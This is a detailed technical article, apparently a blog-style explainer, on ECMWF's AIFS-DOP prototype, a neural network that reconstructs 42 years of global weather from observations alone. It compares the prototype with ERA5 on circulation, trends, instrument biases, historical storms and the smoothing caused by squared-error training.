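Developers of a network usually divide their data by year. They adjust the weights on the training years, use the validation years to choose between versions and decide when to stop training, and keep the test years for a final check. *MarsNet*, for example, uses Mars years 24 to 31 for training, 32 for validation, and 33 and 34 for testing. ECMWF's summary of the preprint does not give the division for the prototype.

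Judging from other AI-DOP work, the last year or two of the prototype are the most likely to fall outside the training period. Boucher and colleagues trained GraphDOP on 10 to 20 years of observations. They evaluated the first AIFS-DOP experiment on June 2021, and the later one-year forecast test ran from 2021 to 2022. Most of the other forty years probably either were used for training or came before the training period.

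Reconstructing a training year is an easier test because training has already adjusted the network's weights to predict the observations it is tested on, even though the network does not receive them as input. The two-station example with a separate weight for each station is the extreme case, since the weights could reproduce both reports exactly and still predict the next week's weather poorly.

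For ordinary linear regression, the size of the advantage is known. If p is the number of fitted weights, n the number of independent observations and σ² the variance of the noise, the expected squared errors are

training data: σ²(1 − p/n)  new measurements under the same conditions: σ²(1 + p/n)

With σ = 1 K and one weight for every five observations, the typical error is 0.89 K on the training data and 1.10 K on new data. A neural network does not follow this formula exactly. Its developers have billions of observations, which should keep the gap between the two errors small. But neighbouring measurements and successive hours resemble each other, so the number of independent observations is much lower. Whole years make better tests than random days, because the training data would include the days on either side of each random day, which have nearly the same weather.

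Training on observations from the years being reconstructed makes a good match with those observations weaker evidence of skill, but it is not a defect in the dataset as a product. ERA5 also uses every observation it can, and a reconstruction of 1995 should benefit from what instruments recorded in 1995.

If training began in, say, 2000, the 1980s would be a harder test than a recent held-back year, because the network would have to work without instruments that were almost always present in training. GraphDOP's training randomly removes observations, but this is much milder than the loss of every modern sounder at once. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes how a change of input caused errors in AIFS. The network had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain, and when an upgrade of the physical model changed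 the soil moisture it received, it began to forecast blobs of rain far from any weather system.

ECMWF could measure this risk directly by taking a well-observed test year, removing the data from every instrument that did not exist in 1981, and seeing how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

### How far "observations alone" holds

Even without a reanalysis as a training target, some model information can enter through the observations, because data providers and forecasting centres often use a weather model to process measurements. *MarsNet* is unusually strict in excluding reanalyses and model output from the inputs, the targets, the starting states and even the statistics used to scale the data. Its developers acknowledge that some model information still enters, because the temperatures from their main instrument come from a calculation that starts from a model climatology, which partly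 determines the values near the ground.

ERA5 may have influenced ECMWF's data through quality control. GraphDOP's developers used ERA5 to remove gross outliers from certain conventional observations, and the prototype's data may have gone through the same check. The effect depends on how strict the check is. If ERA5 is 1 K too cold at some place, and readings there scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 2 K, a check that rejects readings more than 10 K from ERA5 removes practically none of them, and their average stays 1 K above ERA5. A limit of 3 K would remove 18% of the readings, mostly warm ones, and the average of the rest would be only 0.54 K above ERA5. Nearly half of ERA5's error would then have entered the training data. A check for gross outliers should be closer to the first case, except in extreme weather, where ERA5 may be far from the truth.

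Bias correction could have a larger effect. ECMWF's 4D-Var estimates the bias of each satellite channel while it fits the observations, partly by comparing the channel with the model's forecast, so the corrected radiances contain some information from the model. The prototype probably avoided such corrected radiances. McNally and colleagues extracted the AI-DOP data from operational archives in the standard formats that weather services use to exchange reports, which suggests that the values were close to those received. In April 2026 Boucher and colleagues still listed the treatment of systematic errors as a next step.

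Uncorrected data are more independent, but the network then has to handle differences between successive satellites, which can create false trends. *MarsNet* corrects biases without a model by adjusting temperatures from other instruments to match radio occultations, and it reserves whole seasons of occultations for testing. A similar method might work on Earth, but only from about 2001. For the 1980s, radiosondes would have to be the main reference. Modigliani and colleagues say such direct measurements already help calibrate satellites and detect their biases.

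Satellite winds have the clearest link to weather models. To produce these winds, known as atmospheric motion vectors, a data provider tracks a cloud from one image to the next and estimates its height. The usual method compares the cloud's brightness temperature with a temperature profile from a short weather forecast. If the forecast is wrong by 2 K and temperature falls by 6.5 K per kilometre, the height is wrong by about 300 m. If the wind also increases by 5 m/s per kilometre, the vector is wrong by about 1.5 m/s at its assigned height. These errors matter most over the oceans, where there are few radiosonde or aircraft measurements to check the winds against.

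Scatterometer winds are ambiguous because a radar echo usually fits more than one wind direction, and the candidates are often nearly opposite. Providers commonly use a forecast to choose between them. ECMWF's 4D-Var takes in the ambiguous winds and chooses among them during assimilation, but a grid with one wind per cell needs the choice made beforehand. *Machine Learning with satellite data for NWP* (Lean, 2026) describes an experiment in which ECMWF's scientists avoided retrieved winds by training a small network to calculate the radar echo from the model's wind. Assimilating the echoes directly worked about as well as assimilating the winds. AIFS-DOP could in principle take the echoes as input and learn their relation to wind from buoys and ships.

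4D-Var also influenced which observations AI-DOP used first, because McNally and colleagues gave priority to the types that contributed most to ECMWF's existing system. This favours data that 4D-Var already uses well over data that it uses poorly, such as cloudy infrared radiances, although it does not change the measurements themselves.

"Observations alone" is therefore a fair description of how AIFS-DOP learns, though it is least accurate for wind over the oceans. Even where AIFS-DOP is independent of ERA5's model, it is not independent of ERA5, because both datasets rely on many of the same measurements. A bias shared by many radiosondes, or a badly placed motion vector, can push both datasets in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence that such errors are absent.

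### The finished dataset

| | AIFS-DOP prototype | ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1981–2022 | 1940 to the present |
| Interval | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Grid spacing | About 112 km | 31 km |
| Vertical extent | At least to 50 hPa (about 20 km) | 137 levels, to 0.01 hPa (about 80 km) |
| Estimate of uncertainty | None described by ECMWF | Ten-member ensemble |

ECMWF's evaluation of the prototype covers temperature, wind, humidity and geopotential height (the height at which a given pressure occurs), as well as sea-surface temperature and conditions near the ground. Its summary does not list every variable or level. Since the decoder predicts what instruments report, the levels are probably the pressures at which radiosondes routinely report.

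The prototype dataset is much smaller than ERA5. At this spacing, the grid has about 40,000 points, so one variable at one level has about 2.5 billion values over 42 years, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. A hundred such layers would fit on a laptop. Pinnington puts ERA5 at under 5 petabytes, while McNally and colleagues put it at more than 6. For a single layer over the same period, ERA5 has nearly 80 times as many values, because its grid has 13 times as many points and it gives values for six times as many hours.

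By the winter of 2024/25, McNally and colleagues had processed more than 250 billion observations, which took up only 2.5 terabytes. They report that these data are typically denser in space than ERA5's grid and include types of observation that ERA5 never used.

### One working day compared with several years

The years 1981 to 2022 contain 15,340 days, which makes 61,360 global analyses at four per day. ECMWF reports that the trained network produced all of them in one working day, or more than two per second if a working day is eight hours.

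At ERA5's rate of six to nine days of reanalysis per day of computing, one production stream would need 1,704 to 2,557 days, or about 4.7 to 7 years, to cover the same period. The ratio is roughly 2,000 to 1, but the two systems do very different amounts of work.

Resolution accounts for much of the difference. Halving the grid spacing of a weather model quadruples the number of columns and roughly doubles the number of time steps, so the amount of computation rises approximately with the cube of the refinement factor. ERA5's grid is 3.6 times finer than the prototype's. By this rule, a 4D-Var reanalysis at 112 km would run almost 50 times faster and finish in five to eight weeks. The actual speedup could be smaller because some parts of the system do not speed up in proportion, but using fewer vertical levels and no ensemble would reduce the computation further.

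ERA5's hourly fields matter less than they might seem, because a weather model has to compute the hours in between anyway. If AIFS-DOP needed a separate run for each hour, producing an hourly version of the 42-year dataset would take about six working days.

Centres divide a reanalysis period into parts and run them side by side, as ECMWF is doing for ERA6. With six streams, the 4.7 to 7 years needed for a single stream would become 9 to 14 months, plus some overlap while each stream settles down, but the amount of computing would not fall. AIFS-DOP's analyses can also run in parallel, so a working day is a poor measure of the computing used unless the number of processors is known. In live forecasting, Lean gives the time for a complete assimilation and forecast as about 2 minutes with AI-DOP and 2 hours with the physical system, a factor of 60.

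The working day also excludes the time spent training the model and preparing the data. McNally and colleagues call the preparation "a laborious process", and part of it began decades ago, when people collected and standardised the old reports for forecasting and earlier reanalyses.

The network needs to be trained only once, however, and the 42-year run can then be repeated quickly. *MarsNet*'s developers also value speed because it makes experiments on the observing record practical. With AIFS-DOP, a scientist could remove one satellite from the inputs, rerun all 42 years in a day and see where the maps change. A new version with other instruments or a finer grid would need new training, but its developers could still examine four decades of output before deciding what to change next. Reruns with slightly altered inputs could give a first estimate of the uncertainty that comes from the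 observations. To estimate the uncertainty from errors in what the network has learned, ECMWF would need several separately trained networks or one trained to produce an ensemble. Boucher and colleagues listed training with a score designed for ensembles among their next steps.

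## Comparison with ERA5: average circulation, variability and long-term change

ECMWF's scientists averaged the prototype's maps over time, in some cases also around circles of latitude, and compared the results with ERA5. ECMWF reports that the two datasets agree on the broad circulation of the atmosphere, its year-to-year variability and its long-term warming. The agreement is weaker near the poles and in the north–south circulation. ECMWF's summary of the preprint describes most of these results in words ("generally small", "well captured") and gives no differences in kelvin or metres per second.

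### What agreement with ERA5 is worth

Climate researchers often treat ERA5 almost as a measurement. Grise and Seviour (2025), for example, use it to show the "observed" overturning of the atmosphere in a chapter on how well climate models simulate the circulation. But ERA5 is an estimate with errors of its own, and it shares many observations with AIFS-DOP. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical random errors of the two datasets and ρ is the correlation between those errors, the typical difference between the datasets is

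√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If each dataset had a typical error of 1 K and these errors were uncorrelated, the datasets would typically differ by 1.4 K. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the typical difference would be only 0.63 K, less than the error in either dataset. A bias shared by both datasets would not show up in the difference, and where the datasets do differ, the comparison alone is not enough to determine which one is wrong.

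Agreement with ERA5 is stronger evidence of accuracy in regions with few measurements, because a weather model and a neural network have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes when they fill gaps.

Matching ERA5's long-term averages is a fairly easy test, however, because random errors cancel. Training on squared error smooths the output, but this does little harm to the averages, since a network that predicts average weather when the observations are inconclusive still gets the average right. A dataset that repeated one typical January every year could match ERA5's mean January perfectly but would fail on variability and trends, so those comparisons are more informative.

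### Temperature, jets and the tropical circulation

ECMWF's scientists compared the prototype's zonal means, which are averages around a circle of latitude, with ERA5's. The zonal-mean temperatures are generally close, with larger differences in some polar regions. Errors can cancel in a zonal mean, for example if the air is 2 K too warm over the continents and 2 K too cold over the oceans. The comparison would still show a lasting bias at a particular latitude and height, but there seems to be little such bias outside the polar regions.

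The polar differences are not surprising. Polar-orbiting satellites pass near the poles on every orbit and provide plenty of radiances, but emission from snow and ice complicates these measurements, and few radiosondes are available to train a network to interpret them. Bromwich, Ensign and colleagues, in *Major Artifacts in ERA5 2-m Air Temperature Trends over Antarctica*, found false trends in ERA5 both before and during the satellite era, including three spots of spurious change that persist today. Some of the polar difference may therefore come from errors in ERA5, although the prototype is also too humid in dry polar air, which suggests that it has problems too.

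The subtropical jets are bands of strong westerly wind about 12 km up, near 30° latitude in each hemisphere. The prototype reproduces them and the seasonal movement of the circulation. The jets are probably among the easier features to reproduce, since they are strong and persistent, and radiosondes and aircraft measure the northern one every day.

The Hadley cells are harder. In each of the two cells, air rises near the equator, flows towards the pole at high altitude, sinks in the subtropics and returns near the surface. The prototype has their broad structure, but ECMWF says that it represents some aspects of the meridional (north–south) circulation less well. The average wind in this direction is weak, so small errors matter. Scientists measure the strength of a cell by the mass of air that crosses a circle of latitude above a given pressure level each second:

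ψ = (2πa cos φ / g) ∫ [v] dp

Here a is the Earth's radius, φ the latitude, g the acceleration due to gravity and [v] the zonal-mean northward wind. The integral runs from the top of the atmosphere down to the chosen pressure. In the annual mean, the northern cell carries about 100 billion kilograms per second. At 15° N, an error of 0.1 m/s throughout a layer 300 hPa deep changes that transport by 12 billion kilograms per second, or 12%. The same error is only 0.25% of the wind speed in a jet of 40 m/s.

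ERA5's Hadley cells are uncertain. Climate models simulate a weakening northern cell in recent decades, whereas most studies of reanalyses found that it strengthened. Pikovnik and Zaplotnik (2025), in *Radiosonde-Constrained Reconstructions Reveal a Weakening Northern Hadley Circulation*, tried to resolve this disagreement with radiosonde winds. They trained a network to turn monthly mean winds at about 600 points into a global map. They then applied it to the radiosonde measurements and to values from five reanalyses at the same points, so that errors in the gap-filling would affect all the maps in much the same way.

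The northern cell was too weak in all five reanalyses. The shortfall was about 20% in 20CRv3, an American reanalysis that assimilates only surface pressure, and 10–15% in NASA's MERRA-2 and Japan's JRA-3Q. ERA5 and an older Japanese reanalysis, JRA-55, came closest to the radiosondes. In ERA5, the weather model appears to cause the shortfall. The cell weakens during each short forecast, and the observations then only partly restore it.

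AIFS-DOP has no such model, so a Hadley cell somewhat stronger than ERA5's could be an improvement. ECMWF does not say in its summary whether the prototype's circulation is stronger or weaker, but lists this as an area for further work. In Pikovnik and Zaplotnik's reconstructions, the zonal-mean winds from ERA5 and from radiosondes differ by no more than about 0.1 m/s. If the prototype's winds differ from ERA5's by much more than that, the error is probably in the prototype.

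The trend is less certain than the average. All of Pikovnik and Zaplotnik's reconstructions show the northern cell weakening since 1980. Of the original reanalyses, only ERA5 shows a statistically significant weakening, and only when the record extends to 2021 or later. Their network learned how to fill gaps by training on reanalyses, which is a weakness of the method, though retraining it on three other reanalyses gave the same result. Agreement between the prototype and ERA5 on this trend would do little to establish whether it is real.

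The prototype also reproduces two zones where winds converge and air rises. The Intertropical Convergence Zone is the belt near the equator where the trade winds of the two hemispheres meet, and it moves north and south with the seasons. The South Pacific Convergence Zone runs south-east from New Guinea. The prototype also reproduces the areas of subtropical divergence, where winds spread apart.

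The Intertropical Convergence Zone is a better test than the jets because convergence depends on small differences between neighbouring winds, and much of the area is ocean with few direct measurements. Satellite winds cover it, but providers use weather forecasts to process many of them, so the two datasets are not fully independent there. ERA5 is also an imperfect reference for this area. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reports that ERA5's rainfall in the eastern Pacific part of the zone is further from a satellite-based record than that of ERA-Interim, ECMWF's previous reanalysis.

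### Storm tracks and El Niño

Storm tracks are the regions through which mid-latitude weather systems most often travel. ECMWF mapped them by calculating the standard deviation of geopotential height at each point for December to February and for June to August. The prototype puts the tracks in the right places in both hemispheres, with broadly realistic intensity and the right seasonal change.

Smoothing, which leaves averages almost untouched, reduces a standard deviation. If a network's estimate is the best possible average given its inputs, then

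variance of the true weather = variance of the estimate + mean squared error

If the true height has a standard deviation of 150 m, an estimate with a typical error of 50 m has a standard deviation of 141 m, which would look almost right on a map. With a typical error of 100 m, the estimate's standard deviation is only 112 m, and the storm track would look clearly too weak. Realistic intensity therefore suggests that the prototype's errors are well below the size of the weather variations, though they could still be large enough to matter to someone studying a particular day.

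ECMWF made this comparison for 2002 to 2021, when the modern microwave sounder AMSU-A was already in orbit. The southern storm track in the 1980s would be much harder to reconstruct, since it lies mostly over ocean and satellites provided far less data then. According to ECMWF, ERA5 assimilated about 0.75 million observations per day in 1979 and 24 million per day by the end of 2018.

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and shifts rainfall and winds across the tropics. La Niña is the corresponding cooling. The prototype represents both in its sea-surface temperature anomalies and in the accompanying changes in tropical circulation. In strong events the sea-surface temperature differs from normal by more than 2 K, so a bias of a few tenths of a kelvin would hardly affect the signal.

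ERA5 takes its sea-surface temperatures from complete maps produced elsewhere, using one product up to 2007 and another afterwards. The prototype's maps of El Niño at the sea surface are therefore compared with specialised ocean products, while its changes in wind are compared with ERA5's own analysis. Agreement on both is fairly good evidence that the network has learned how the tropical atmosphere varies with the ocean below, or at least that the observations of each are good enough to show this relationship.

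### Volcanic eruptions and warming

Large volcanic eruptions put sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that absorb radiation and warm the surrounding air for a year or two. The surface and lower atmosphere cool slightly. The prototype's period includes two such eruptions, El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991. ECMWF reports that the prototype captures the effects of major eruptions well.

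This is impressive if it holds up in detail, because established reanalyses have had difficulty with the warming after Pinatubo. *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* (Simmons, Soci and colleagues, 2020) explains why ERA-Interim underestimated it. ERA-Interim's weather model contained no volcanic droplets, so its forecasts stayed too cool. When satellites measured warmer air, the system treated part of the warming as instrument error and removed it. ERA5, whose model uses data on volcanic particles, matches the radiosondes more closely.

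AIFS-DOP has no weather model whose forecasts could cause it to treat the warming as an instrument fault. But at most two large eruptions were available for training, and the training data may have included neither if the training years began after them.

The prototype also shows the long-term warming of the troposphere (the lowest 10 to 15 km) and of near-surface air over land. There is little doubt that this warming is real. ECMWF's Copernicus assessment of climate models finds tropospheric warming and stratospheric cooling at all latitudes in both the models and ERA5. Thousands of weather stations record the near-surface warming over land directly, so the prototype only has to reproduce a signal already present in its input.

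Unless the year is one of its inputs, AIFS-DOP cannot simply learn that later years are warmer and has to obtain the trend from the observations. It could underestimate the trend where observations are sparse. Suppose a region warms by 1.0 K between 1981 and 2022, from 0.5 K below the training average to 0.5 K above it. If the observations determine 60% of the departure from that average in 1981 and 95% in 2022, and the network uses the average for the rest, its estimates are −0.30 K and +0.48 K. The reconstructed warming is then 0.78 K, even if every instrument was accurate.

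Reanalyses that use a weather model have a similar problem, except that they revert to the model's climate. *Low frequency variability and trends in surface air temperature and humidity*, an ECMWF study of ERA5 and other datasets, finds problems where the background has a large bias and observation coverage changes over time.

ERA5 is a better reference for temperature at some heights than at others. Hersbach et al. and Simmons et al. compared ERA5's global averages with those of ERA-Interim, JRA-55 and MERRA-2.

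| Pressure level | Approximate height | Differences between the reanalyses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa | 5.5 km | Small throughout |
| 100 hPa | 16 km | Before 2006, about as large as the changes over time |
| 50 and 70 hPa | 18–20 km | Much smaller than the change over the decades |
| 2 and 3 hPa | 40 km | 6–8 K between ERA5 and JRA-55 in the early years, 4–5 K recently |

The reanalyses are consistent on tropospheric warming, so a reconstruction that agrees with ERA5 on it also agrees with the others. Near 100 hPa, ERA5 is too uncertain for judging a small trend. Its rainfall trend over land is also questionable. ERA5 has a decline between the 1980s and the 2000s that rain-gauge records do not show, and Hersbach and colleagues could not explain it.

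### How a new satellite creates a false trend

Suppose the true temperature of a layer of air stays at 220 K from 1981 to 2022, and a reconstruction takes 80% of its estimate from a satellite sounder and 20% from radiosondes. In mid-1998, a new sounder replaces the old one and reads 0.5 K too warm.

| | Sounder | Radiosondes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until mid-1998 | 220.0 K | 220.0 K | 220.0 K |
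| From mid-1998 | 220.5 K | 220.0 K | 220.4 K |

The series jumps by 0.4 K although the air has not changed, so fitting a straight line to it gives a false trend. If a jump of size d occurs a fraction f of the way through a series of T years, the fitted slope is 6df(1 − f)/T. Here d is 0.4 K, f is 0.42 and T is 42 years, which gives a false warming of 0.14 K per decade. The Earth's surface warmed by about 0.2 K per decade over this period, so even a small error in one instrument matters.

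The remedy is to estimate the sounder's bias and subtract it. In the example, the new sounder reads 0.5 K above the radiosondes on average, so subtracting 0.5 K removes the jump. ERA5's 4D-Var estimates a set of bias parameters, β, together with the state of the atmosphere, which adds one term to the cost function:

½ (β − βᵇ)ᵀ B_β⁻¹ (β − βᵇ)

The method also subtracts the estimated bias, bᵢ, from the misfit between observations and model, which becomes

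yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x₀)) − bᵢ(x₀, β)

Each channel of each instrument on each satellite has its own small set of parameters. βᵇ contains their values from the previous window, and B_β limits how fast they can change. For most satellite channels, the previous estimate has the weight of 5,000 observations, so one day of unusual data has little effect.

If the system could correct every instrument freely, it could make them all agree with a biased model. ERA5's producers therefore leave some observations uncorrected within 4D-Var and call them anchors. These include radio occultations and radiosonde temperatures, though the producers adjust the radiosonde biases separately beforehand.

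Anchors can also introduce errors. In the upper stratosphere, where radiosondes do not reach, ERA-Interim used the highest channel of one sounder as its anchor until August 1998, then switched abruptly to a channel of AMSU-A. The switch raised its global temperature at 1 hPa by about 5 K. ERA5 used both instruments together for several years, which made the initial jump smaller and spread out the change.

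If a system's bias correction adapts readily to changes in the measurements, it can remove a real signal, as ERA-Interim's did after the Pinatubo eruption. Without that adaptation, the system keeps the real signal but also every fault of a new instrument.

### ERA5's cold bias of 2000 to 2006

From 2000 to 2006, ERA5 is clearly too cold in the lower stratosphere. Simmons and colleagues found that the short forecasts used to produce ERA5's analyses were substantially colder than radiosondes in those years, although *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a paper on an AI forecasting model trained on ERA5, describes the bias as warm. Higher up, around 5 to 7 hPa, the same cause raised temperatures by about 3 K.

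The cause was a setting in the assimilation rather than a new satellite. ERA5's producers used one version of the long-term part of B, the matrix of expected forecast errors, for 1979 to 1999 and another from 2000. They derived the later version from a recent period with many observations. In that version, forecast errors extend over shorter distances, so each radiosonde corrected a smaller area. For temperature at 10 hPa over the tropical Pacific, for example, the distance fell from 425 km to 260 km.

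ERA5's weather model is too cold in the lower stratosphere, and the radiosondes no longer had enough influence to counteract this. The bias correction applied to satellite data made the error worse. If the model is 1 K too cold, an accurate satellite appears to read 1 K too warm, so the system subtracts 1 K from its measurements, which then agree with the model. The problem largely disappeared during 2006, when a new group of satellites began to supply enough radio occultations to anchor the temperatures.

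ECMWF reran these seven years with the earlier version of the matrix and released the result as ERA5.1. It fits the radiosondes about as well as ERA-Interim and removes most of the break at the start of 2000. In the lower and middle troposphere it is almost identical to ERA5, so the error does not affect comparisons of tropospheric warming. At 50 hPa, however, the error in the original ERA5 should make it differ from the prototype in these years.

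If AIFS-DOP's temperature at 50 hPa continues smoothly through January 2000 while ERA5's drops, the network has not reproduced a known error in ERA5. If AIFS-DOP's temperature also drops, some of ERA5's error may have reached the training data, perhaps through quality control.

### False trends in the prototype

*GraphDOP* lists bias corrections for individual instruments among the things that make 4D-Var laborious to set up. ECMWF does not describe an equivalent step in AIFS-DOP.

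Training can correct for some differences between instruments. If the old sounder, MSU, and its successor, AMSU-A, are separate inputs, the network can learn how each relates to radiosonde temperatures, so a constant offset between the two does no harm. This requires training years that include both instruments. Training does not correct for differences between satellites that carry the same type of instrument unless the inputs identify which satellite each measurement came from. A slow drift in one instrument would be even harder to correct, because the network's weights stay the same for all 42 years.

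ECMWF's summary of the preprint does not mention a test for jumps when instruments change. The comparison with ERA5 would have made a jump of several kelvin in the prototype alone obvious. But a jump of a few tenths of a kelvin, which is enough to distort a trend, could easily go unnoticed on a plot that also shows the effects of El Niño and volcanic eruptions.

In *AIMIP Phase 1*, participants train their models on 1979 to 2014, and the organisers compare performance in those years with performance in 2015 to 2024. A version of AIFS-DOP similarly trained on data up to 2014 would show whether the network can follow warming beyond the range of temperatures in its training data.

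Machine learning can also help correct for breaks in the observations. *Reconstructing Carbon Monoxide Reanalysis with Machine Learning* (2026) trained neural networks to predict how a carbon monoxide reanalysis differs from a simulation without assimilation. The networks could then compensate for lost or changed satellite data in monthly averages. But this method needs a physical simulation of the whole period, which AIFS-DOP does without.

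ECMWF's AI-DOP team names planned and unplanned changes in the observing system as a challenge for real-time forecasting. A shift of 0.4 K may matter little in a forecast for the next few days, but it would make the prototype unsuitable for measuring climate change at that height. MSU and AMSU-A were both in orbit for several years after 1998, so ECMWF could measure such shifts directly by reconstructing those years once without MSU and once without AMSU-A. The average difference between the two versions would show how large a jump the change of instrument causes.

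## Four historical weather events and the loss of fine detail

Long-term averages are a poor test of how well a dataset represents a particular day's weather, so ECMWF's scientists also compared the prototype with ERA5 for four well-known events. ECMWF reports that the prototype reproduces the large-scale structure of all four, with some features weaker or smoother than in ERA5. ECMWF's summary includes maps but gives no pressures or wind speeds. The loss of detail should depend largely on a feature's size relative to the 112 km grid.

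| Event | Feature | Typical width of such a feature | Width in grid lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic polar-vortex split, 2002 | Each half of the vortex | 3,000 km | 27 |
| Great Storm, 1987 | The low as a whole | 1,500 km | 13 |
| Atmospheric river, 2021 | The band of moist air | 500 km | 4 to 5 |
| Hurricane Irma, 2017 | The ring of strongest winds | 50 km | Less than half |

### The Antarctic polar vortex, 2002

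In winter, strong westerly winds circle the cold air in the stratosphere over Antarctica. This polar vortex normally lasts well into spring. But in late September 2002, huge waves spreading up from the lower atmosphere stretched the vortex and split it in two. Similar splits happen over the Arctic every few years, but this is the only one on record over Antarctica.

The maps show the geopotential height of the 50 hPa level, about 20 km up. Tightly packed contours surround two vortex centres on either side of Antarctica. The prototype closely follows ERA5's pattern.

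The 2002 case is the best evidence of the four that the network relies on the observations of the day. If it had filled in typical September weather, the map would show a single vortex. The network may have been trained on the 2002 data, but it is unlikely to have memorised this day because the same weights have to work for every other day.

The available instruments also suited the task. The height of a pressure level depends on the average temperature of the air below it, and AMSU-A measured the temperature of deep layers on every pass near the pole. A 1 K error in the average temperature between 500 and 50 hPa changes the height of the 50 hPa level by 67 m, while the vortex centres were many hundreds of metres lower than their surroundings. ERA5's cold bias from 2000 to 2006 affects this level but is too small to change the pattern.

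### The Great Storm of 1987

On the night of 15 to 16 October 1987, a deep low moved from the Bay of Biscay across southern England, where its winds blew down about 15 million trees. ECMWF's maps of wind speed and pressure over Europe show that the prototype reproduced the low and the broad area of strong winds around it.

The worst gusts probably came from a sting jet, a stream of air that descends from a few kilometres up and is only tens of kilometres wide. ERA5's grid is too coarse to represent such a jet properly, and the prototype's is coarser still. The good match between them therefore applies to the low as a whole, not to the winds that did the most damage. AI models trained on ERA5 had a similar weakness when forecasting Storm Ciarán, which struck north-west Europe in November 2023. They captured the storm's rapid development and its position relative to the jet stream, but all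 underestimated its peak winds.

The Great Storm is the only one of the four events that happened before the first AMSU-A went into orbit in 1998. Around midnight its centre was still over the sea, and by 09:00 it had crossed the dense network of English weather stations. ERA5's use of later observations could therefore explain part of any difference in the low's strength or position at midnight.

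### An atmospheric river, 2021

An atmospheric river is a long band of moist air in which strong winds carry water vapour towards the pole. The one in ECMWF's comparison ran along the west coast of North America. It was probably the event of 24 October 2021, which brought exceptional rain to northern California. Lean and colleagues had already used that event as a case study for AI-DOP.

The prototype reproduces the band's overall pattern, and the grid should blur it only slightly. If the moisture has a smooth, bell-shaped profile across a band 500 km wide, averaging over 112 km lowers the peak by about 1%. Rainfall on land is harder to capture because it depends on where mountains force the air to rise, and the Sierra Nevada is only about one grid length wide. A hydrologist could use a map like this to see when the moisture arrived but not to work out which valleys flooded.

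This event is also the most likely of the four to come from a year that the developers kept out of the training data.

### Hurricane Irma, 2017

Hurricane Irma crossed the northern Caribbean and then hit Florida in September 2017. According to its best track (the US National Hurricane Center's final reconstruction of a storm's path and strength), it had sustained winds of about 80 m/s and a central pressure of 914 hPa when it reached Barbuda on 6 September.

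The prototype reproduces the hurricane's large-scale circulation. ECMWF describes the intensity in its maps as close to ERA5's in all four cases, but also reports that the prototype underestimates hurricane intensity, as one would expect at 112 km resolution.

Some simple geometry shows why. In a strong hurricane, the fastest winds form a ring around a nearly calm eye, often only 20 to 50 km from the centre. The whole ring can fit inside one grid cell. Suppose the wind is 80 m/s at 25 km from the centre and then decreases with the square root of the distance, which is a common approximation. If one grid point lies in the eye, the nearest others are 112 km away, where the wind is

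80 × √(25/112) = 38 m/s

So even a perfect reconstruction would have less than half the true maximum at these points. Moving the grid could put a point inside the ring, but a grid value normally represents an average over its cell, so the peak would still be lost.

The smallest feature a grid can represent is wider than one cell. A wave needs at least two grid lengths, with one point for the crest and one for the trough. Weather models usually need about four to eight grid lengths to represent a feature realistically, because they calculate how it develops from differences between neighbouring points. On a 112 km grid, that is 450 to 900 km. AIFS-DOP does not calculate the weather this way, so the rule applies only loosely. But its observations are on the same grid, so much of the information about the core is lost before the network receives it.

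By the same rule, ERA5 resolves features of about 120 to 250 km and cannot represent Irma's core properly either. *Hurricane Forecasting* (2020), which uses machine learning to predict the paths and strength of tropical cyclones, warns that reanalyses underestimate the size of these storms, especially the large ones. The study took each storm's position from best-track data and used ERA5 maps, reduced to a one-degree grid, to describe the winds and pressure patterns that influence its development. The prototype has nearly the same grid spacing and might serve that purpose, but the storm's intensity would still have to come from another source.

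### How squared error weakens a storm

Training on squared error also makes storms too weak, and a finer grid would not fix this. GraphDOP uses a squared-error loss, and AIFS-DOP probably does too, since Boucher and colleagues still listed a different type of loss as a next step in April 2026.

Suppose the observations show that a deep low exists, but it is equally likely to be at either of two places, A and B. The pressure is 960 hPa where the low is and 1000 hPa at the other place. The table gives the squared error, averaged over the two places, for three possible estimates.

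| Estimate | Pressure at A | Pressure at B | Error if the low is at A | Error if the low is at B | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low at A | 960 | 1000 | 0 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Low at B | 1000 | 960 | 1,600 | 0 | 800 |
| Average of the two | 980 | 980 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

At each place, the expected error of an estimate x is ½(x − 960)² + ½(x − 1000)², which is smallest at the average, x = 980. Training therefore pushes the network towards a map with two shallow lows, even though that map is certain to be wrong.

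Averaging weakens wind more, because wind has a direction. Halfway between A and B, the wind blows at 40 m/s, from the south if the low is to the west and from the north if the low is to the east, so the average is zero.

Averaging over uncertain positions weakens small storms more than large ones. If a low has a bell-shaped profile with radius s, and its position is uncertain by d in each direction, the averaged low keeps a fraction s²/(s² + d²) of its true depth. With d = 50 km, a large Atlantic low with s = 300 km keeps 97% of its depth, while a hurricane core with s = 50 km keeps only half, before any loss from the grid. ECMWF's four cases fit this pattern, although the grid alone would produce much the same one.

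Typhoon forecasts also show that a storm's intensity can be much harder to predict than its position. *Machine Learning (ML)–Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models* (2025) evaluates FuXi, an AI weather model trained on ERA5, on all the western North Pacific typhoons of 2024. Combining FuXi with a physics-based typhoon model reduced three-day forecast errors by 16.5% for position and 59.7% for intensity. FuXi's typhoons are too weak even though its grid is about four times finer than the prototype's one-degree grid. The cause could be squared-error training, the weak storms in ERA5 itself, or a grid that is still too coarse. AIFS-DOP at least does not copy ERA5's weak storms.

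### The missing kinetic energy

ECMWF also found that the prototype has less small-scale kinetic energy than ERA5. Kinetic energy per kilogram of air is half the square of the wind speed, and an energy spectrum shows how much of it is in motions of each size. Scientists calculate a spectrum by splitting a global wind map into waves of different lengths, much as one can split a sound into low and high notes, and adding up the energy at each wavelength.

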